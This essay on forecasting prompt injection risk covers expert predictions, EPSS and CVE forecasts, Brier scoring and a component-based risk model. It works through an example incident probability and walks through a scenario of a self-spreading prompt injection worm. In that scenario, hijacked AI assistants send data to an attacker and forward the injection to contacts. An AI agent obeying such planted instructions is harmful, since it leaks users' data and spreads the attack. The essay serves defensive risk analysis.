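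Five participants thought prompt injection wouldn't be very bad in 2025. Their forecasts were more specific than most, which makes them easier to check.

Yiming Zhang guessed that total damage would be below $10 million, because people wouldn't give agents enough access for an injection to do much harm. The incident databases count cases but don't add up losses, so there is no total to compare with this figure. The best-known injections of 2025 were demonstrations, which fits the forecast, but the public record would look the same if thefts had gone unnoticed. The forecast has probably held for publicly known damage. Zhang's reason for it is weaker now, because companies routinely give agents access to files, tools and accounts. A forecaster should check whether that reason still applies before reusing the $10 million figure for a later year.

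Javier Rando expected attackers to find methods that were more profitable and took less effort than prompt injection. Rando argued that prompt injection is slow and has a "sparse success signal", meaning that an attacker learns little from a failed attempt about how close it came to working. This forecast has the most support. It fits the evidence from criminal forums and decoy AI servers, and the most serious publicly known AI attack of 2025, the spying campaign with Claude Code, misused a model rather than injecting prompts into one. Some people in the poll also worried about AI-assisted hacking and scams.

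Juliette Pluto predicted that no news story about an indirect prompt injection in the wild would appear in two major newspapers. This is the easiest of the forecasts to check by searching newspaper archives, although a judge would still have to decide whether a researcher's demonstration on a live product counts as "in the wild". The outcome also depends partly on what journalists choose to cover, since they could miss an important theft or put an amusing prank on the front page.

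The public evidence therefore favours the sceptics for 2025, at least on the scale of the harm, but it doesn't show that they were better forecasters in general. The participants were one researcher's contacts at one conference. Hardly anyone gave a number, and nobody gave a probability, so we can't tell a confident sceptic from one who thought a disaster was 40% likely.

A better survey would ask for the probability of an event that an outsider can check, such as a company reporting a loss of at least $1 million from an indirect prompt injection before the end of 2027. It would also ask how likely such a loss is to become public. Someone who expects ten such losses, each with a 5% chance of being reported, should put the probability of at least one report at about 40%, if the cases are independent. Someone who expects only one loss, with a 50% chance of being reported, should give about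 the same answer, even though the two disagree widely about how many losses will occur.

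## Risk models: forecasting from attackers, attempts and success

Public records contain too few confirmed prompt injections for forecasters to extend a past trend. They can instead estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the share of attempts that succeed and the harm each success does, then multiply these together. People who forecast attacks on ordinary software have much better data, and their methods show what such an estimate needs.

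### Forecasting attacks on known flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a known software flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, writes the score as a conditional probability:

EPSS = *P*(exploitation within 30 days | the flaw has a published CVE entry)

The vertical bar means "given that". A machine learning program updates the scores daily, using about 1,400 signals such as published exploit code and threat reports. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the latest version, which was released in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. The new version scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones, while the old version scored 0.514 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Empirical Security runs the system and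 sells support for it, but the scores are free, so outsiders can check them against later attacks.

The scores are meant to be calibrated, so attackers should exploit about 20% of the flaws scored at 20%. This makes them useful because calibrated probabilities can be added up. Suppose a company has 400 unpatched flaws, 380 scored at 0.1% and 20 at 20%. In the next month, it should expect attackers to exploit about 4.4 of them somewhere, and fixing the 20 high-scoring flaws removes 91% of that total. By contrast, a policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more covers over half of all published vulnerabilities.

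CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, stresses that an EPSS score is the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a given flaw. The attempt may fail or target a different organization, so the score doesn't forecast break-ins at a particular company.

EPSS is of little use for most prompt injection, because many injections never get a CVE entry. Without one, EPSS has no product name, weakness category or published exploit to use as inputs. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* describes inputs that depend closely on the CVE catalogue, including product and severity data for each entry, the flaws that Shodan scans for, and reports from the bug bounty company HackerOne.

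A single entry for prompt injection wouldn't solve this. Someone tries it somewhere every day, so its score would be close to 100%, and a company could learn nothing from it about its own assistant. Separate entries for each attack text would go out of date as soon as attackers changed the wording. EPSS can still help with injections that researchers report as a flaw in a specific product, if the flaw gets a CVE entry.

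### FIRST's forecast for 2026

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) forecasts how many new CVE entries will appear each year. In February, it predicted a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). Each end of the interval differs from the median by about a factor of two. FIRST considered 70,000 to 100,000 entries "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026).

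Gamblin (2026), who works on FIRST's forecasts, checked the forecast against four months of data in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. There were 20,293 new entries by the end of April, 46% more than the 13,873 expected. That percentage overstates the published forecast's error, because the expected figure comes from a monthly forecast that totals only 43,757 for the year. Scaled up to FIRST's published median, the expected figure would have been about 18,800, and the real count was only 8% higher. Gamblin's revised total for the year, 65,632, is also well inside the original interval, so the published forecast had done reasonably well.

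Much of the growth came from changes in record-keeping. GitHub published 4,313 entries in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it added CVE numbers to old advisories. VulnCheck, a company that assigns numbers to flaws nobody else has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Their combined increase was about 4,300 entries, or two thirds of the excess over the monthly forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise to both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, but by Gamblin's count in May, flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of entries.

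Gamblin also expected only 47 of the 7,773 entries GitHub would publish from May to December to be urgent. He counted a flaw as urgent if it was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities or had an EPSS score above 10%. A team that hired staff in proportion to the total would therefore hire far too many. Teams dealing with prompt injection could make the same mistake if a database began to record every planted instruction, since most are harmless.

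### Scoring a team's own forecasts

A company's security team has no catalogue to tell it whether somebody will hijack its email assistant next year. Its members can each write down a probability, compare their reasons and revise their estimates. Afterwards, they can measure how well they did with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

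*N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given for an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a team forecasts ten events, and two happen. A member who said 60% for those two and 10% for the other eight scores (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.04. Another member who said 20% for all ten scores 0.16. Both expected two events in total, but the first member could tell which were more likely. A third member who said 0% for all ten scores 0.20.

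A Brier score for a single rare event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If one person gives a hijacking a 4% chance and another gives it 30%, and a year passes without one, they score 0.0016 and 0.09. The first score looks much better, but both people thought a year without a hijacking was more likely than not. The team would learn faster by adding questions it can settle within weeks, such as whether its testers will get the assistant to send out a dummy file within two days, or whether more than ten blocked injections will appear in the logs this quarter.

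### Nine scenarios of AI-assisted hacking

In December 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI published a much more ambitious attempt to forecast from the parts of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios in which attackers use AI to help them hack. For each, they estimated the expected harm in a year:

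Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They ranked the attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 (an amateur) to OC5 (the best units of the most capable states). The last column of the table shows how the estimated harm changed when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025 instead of no AI.

| Attackers | Target | Attack | Harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
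| OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher |
| OC2 | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
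| OC4 | Small electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC4 | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC5 | Defence contractor | Spying with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 categories, called tactics, such as getting into a system, moving to other machines and taking data out. The researchers kept only the tactics essential to each attack. They estimated the chance of completing each one, given success at the step before, and multiplied these probabilities together.

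The ransomware attack on smaller firms shows how quickly the chances fall. Without AI, the researchers put collecting the victim's data at 90%, controlling the malware remotely at 90% and encrypting the files at 80%. Those three steps alone give 65%, and including the harder ones brings the chance of success down to 6.4%. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each and $0.8 million in harm per success, the yearly total is:

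10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The researchers then checked whether the result was plausible. It implied ransom income of $2.1 million per group, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. If everyone in that line of crime earned as much, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This kind of check can expose an absurd input, but nobody has published a total for prompt injection losses to compare against.

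### How the experts made their estimates

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers needed to link what a model can do in tests to what criminals can do with it. They used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes. For example, they might ask how likely a group was to get into a firm's network with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

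Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and revised their estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the nine covered only the ransomware attack on smaller firms.

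For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. The results for most of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a single language model.

In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the model multiplies its inputs, so the increase in harm based on the humans' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

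In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They found a similar split, in which the models' estimates matched people's fairly well for probabilities but less well for numbers of attackers and attempts. Fritz had also worked on the original study, so the check wasn't entirely independent.

Their study also shows how much an ambiguous question can affect the answers. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount from those who paid, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Human panels can't easily repeat a study with a clarified question, because a three-round Delphi study usually takes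 three to four months.

### What the model found

Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, so AI seemed to increase both the number of attacks and their quality. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent sign that AI helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones, so their results don't clearly support claims that it mainly benefits amateurs.

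In the two scenarios where AI reduced the harm, part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of the method. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools of 2025 might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. The narrower ranges cut off the rare, very costly attacks, which lowered the average.

The next table gives the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller firms with the AI of October 2025. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of simulated results.

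| Factor | Range | Most likely value | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 4 to 58 | 12 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | 215 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% to 15% | 1.6% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | $0.70 million | 7 |
| Total harm per year | $8.8 million to $1.7 billion | $103 million | 199 |

The most likely total with AI is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI. The two figures were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The average of that distribution is much higher because some simulated totals exceed a billion dollars.

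Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article in which the developers explain the model, defends publishing them anyway, citing a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. That study drew heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had traced much of the risk to seemingly minor failures, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with failures of that kind.

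One commenter on the article would rather ask experts directly how much damage a new AI model will do. He thinks multiplying separate estimates ignores how people respond. More criminals try an attack if it becomes profitable, and companies spend more on defence if losses mount. The risk model's developers acknowledge that it treats the factors as independent and doesn't change over time, but they think experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Breaking the forecast into parts also shows where people disagree. A sensible compromise, which the developers hope to try, is to ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate when they differ.

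### From misuse of AI to attacks on AI

The nine scenarios cover criminals who use AI against other targets, not people who attack an AI system. To apply the method to prompt injection, a team has to change the inputs to every factor.

| Part of the model | Misuse of AI | Prompt injection of a company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Groups able to hack the target | People who can write or copy an injection and have a reason to |
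| Attempts | Attacks per group | Hostile texts that the agent reads |
| Success | ATT&CK steps | Reaching the agent, getting it to obey and getting the data out |
| Harm | Ransom and recovery costs | Whatever the agent's access allows |
| Test results used | Hacking benchmarks | Attacks on the agent itself |

A more capable AI usually helps the attacker in the misuse model, but in the injection model the AI belongs to the defender, and a newer one may resist attacks better. It may also do more damage once hijacked, because companies give capable agents access to more systems.

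Jailbreaks also matter in the misuse model, but Murray and colleagues left them out. They assumed that every attacker could use all of the AI's abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using an altered open-weight model. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. It would be close to 1 for an open-weight model without safeguards. For a well-protected commercial model, it could be close to 1 for an expert and much lower for a beginner, so leaving out this factor exaggerates the threat from beginners more than the threat from experts.

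### A worked forecast

Consider a company whose agent reads 2,000 outside messages a day, or 730,000 a year. Assume that 1 in 100,000 is a hostile injection and that 0.5% of these succeed. The expected number of incidents per year is:

730,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.005 = 0.0365

If incidents happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*^(−0.0365), or about 3.6%. With ten times as many attempts, the expected number of incidents rises to 0.365 and the chance of at least one to about 31%. The chance rises less than tenfold because some of the extra incidents would happen in years that already had one.

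Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the expected number of incidents, but the team's estimates could be further off for some inputs than for others. The table below changes one input at a time, using ranges chosen for illustration.

| Input | Range | Chance of an incident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages read | 700,000 to 760,000 | 3.4% to 3.7% |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% to 2.5% | 0.7% to 17% |
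| Share that are hostile | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% to 31% |

The company can count its messages exactly. It can measure the success rate by attacking a copy of its own agent, although competitions and red-team tests show how much the result depends on who attacks. The share of hostile messages is the least certain of the three numbers and affects the forecast most. It depends on how many people want to attack this company, and the company sees only the attempts it detects. Web scans offer little help, because very few of the planted instructions they found were meant to steal anything.

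The two uncertain inputs may also be correlated. If someone publishes an injection that works on the company's agent, both the success rate and the number of people trying go up. A tenfold rise in both would increase the expected number of incidents a hundredfold, to 3.65 a year, which varying one input at a time would not show.

A team that is unsure about the hostile share should average the chances its estimates give, rather than report only the middle one. If it considers 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely, the resulting chances are 0.4%, 3.6% and 31%. They average about 11.5%, most of which comes from the worst case.

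### When one attack works many times

The worked forecast assumes that each hostile message succeeds or fails independently, but messages that reuse a text tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent and each receives 7.3 hostile messages a year, as in the example. If each text either always works or never does, and 0.5% of texts work, the expected total is 36.5 incidents a year however many different texts there are. But the fewer texts there are, the more the incidents cluster.

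| Different texts in use | Copies of each | Chance of any incident in a year | Incidents caused by one working text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,300 | 1 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 73 | 39% | 73 |
| 10 | 730 | 5% | 730 |
| 1 | 7,300 | 0.5% | 7,300 |

With ten texts in use, there is a 78% chance of five years without an incident. The average risk is still the same as in the first row, where even one year without an incident is practically impossible. A forecaster who assumed that incidents were independent would wrongly take those five years as proof that the agent was very safe.

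This matters less to any one company. With ten texts whose copies arrive at random, its own chance of an incident in a year is about 2.6% instead of 3.6%. It matters much more to the agent's developer, who might have to deal with hundreds of victims at once, and to an insurer that covers many of them. An insurer can cover 36 separate claims a year from its premiums, but 730 claims in a week might bankrupt it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warns that simultaneous cyberattacks on many organisations increase this "accumulation risk" for insurers.

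### Miessler's worm

An injection that spreads by itself would produce the largest clusters. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler described how this could happen. An attacker spends months collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read incoming text. The attacker waits until enough people have connected AI to their messages, which Miessler expected in late 2026 or early 2027, and then sends out several new injections that work on many models. Each one makes the victim's AI send data to the attacker and forward the injection to the victim's contacts.

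In Miessler's loud version of the attack, the attacker publishes everything at once, so victims find out within hours and change their passwords. In the quiet version, he steals passwords and uses them sparingly, and victims may not notice for months. The quiet version would also be worse for forecasters, because thousands of compromised assistants might not add a single case to an incident database.

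Whether an injection spreads depends on how many new victims each victim produces on average:

*R* = messages forwarded × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × chance that the injection works

Suppose each hijacked assistant writes to 200 people, and 10% of them use the same product. If the injection works 0.5% of the time, *R* is 0.1 and the worm soon dies out. If it works half the time, *R* is 10, and the fifth round could reach 100,000 new victims for each initial one. Growth would be slower in practice because people share contacts and the provider would try to block the text. Still, an average success rate of 0.5% does not rule out a large outbreak if a few texts work far more often.

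Parts of the scenario are plausible. In 2024, researchers built Morris II, a prompt injection that copies itself, and in the prompt injection competitions, attacks that beat the strongest model often worked on others. Miessler also expected open-weight models to catch up with GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027, which would give attackers strong models without restrictions. AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests this was reasonable, at least for hacking.

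But Miessler gives no evidence that anyone has been collecting targets and waiting. Waiting would also be risky for a criminal, because a rival could strike first or a model update could stop the injections from working. Miessler doesn't give a probability either, so nobody can score his forecast. A team could turn it into a question with a clear answer, such as whether a major AI provider will confirm by the end of June 2027 that a self-spreading injection has compromised at least 1,000 customers' assistants.

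Researchers have made numerical estimates for a related danger, worms that spread through software flaws instead of prompts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, surveyed security experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let many more attackers build the exploits such worms need. The survey was a small pilot, and its result can't be applied to prompt injection. But its question is a good model because it is about a single extreme event, which an average yearly loss can hide.

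### Updating the forecast

A forecast based on assumed inputs should change once the team has its own evidence. In the worked example, the team gave equal weight to three values for the hostile share and estimated an 11.5% chance of an incident in a year. Suppose it now checks 100,000 incoming messages. The expected number of hostile ones is 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on which value is right. If the team finds none, the highest value becomes very unlikely and the chance of an incident falls to about 1.3%. If it finds three, the middle value becomes the most likely and the chance is about 6.5%. These figures assume that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only half of the hostile messages and find none, the estimate should be about 1.7%.

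Other signs can appear before anyone attacks the company. BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026) argues that the wider risk from AI-assisted hacking will depend on who has access to the best tools, the computing power to run them and a financial reason to use them. For prompt injection, a team could watch for three corresponding changes:

- someone publishes an injection that works on the team's own product
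- criminals start selling a tool that needs no knowledge of prompts
- a confirmed theft shows that this kind of attack pays

The last of these should probably change the forecast most, since the sceptics' best argument is that criminals have easier ways to make money.

The company can also lower the risk without knowing how many people will attack. If staff have to approve every message that sends data outside, and this stops nine in ten otherwise successful attacks, expected incidents fall from 0.0365 to 0.00365. A tenfold drop in hostile messages would have the same effect, but the company can't bring that about. Like other limits on what an agent may do, the approval rule should still work against a new attack text that is spreading quickly. It would be much less effective if staff approved requests without reading them.

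A limit on outgoing messages would be especially useful against a worm. In the example with an *R* of 10, each hijacked assistant wrote to 200 people. If every company let its assistant contact only ten people without approval, *R* would fall to 0.5 and the outbreak would die out, with each initial victim leading to an average of one more. One company's limit would mainly protect its contacts, not the company itself. To set such limits, a company first has to know every place where an AI reads outside text, which is Miessler's main advice.

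Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) supports spending on limits of this kind. The cyber insurer concluded from its claims since January 2024 that how well a victim contains an attack matters far more than how often attackers try. Claims are a poor record of failed attempts, so they can't show that the number of attempts is unimportant. They are a better guide to why some successful attacks cost more than others.

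Each forecast also needs a date for its next review. The essay on skill and ability in Schneier on Security quotes a warning from the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. Gamblin revised the CVE forecast after less than three months, and a quarterly review seems reasonable for an AI agent too. Some changes require an earlier review. If the provider replaces the model, the team has to measure the success rate again, and if the agent gains access to the payment system, the old estimate of harm no longer applies.
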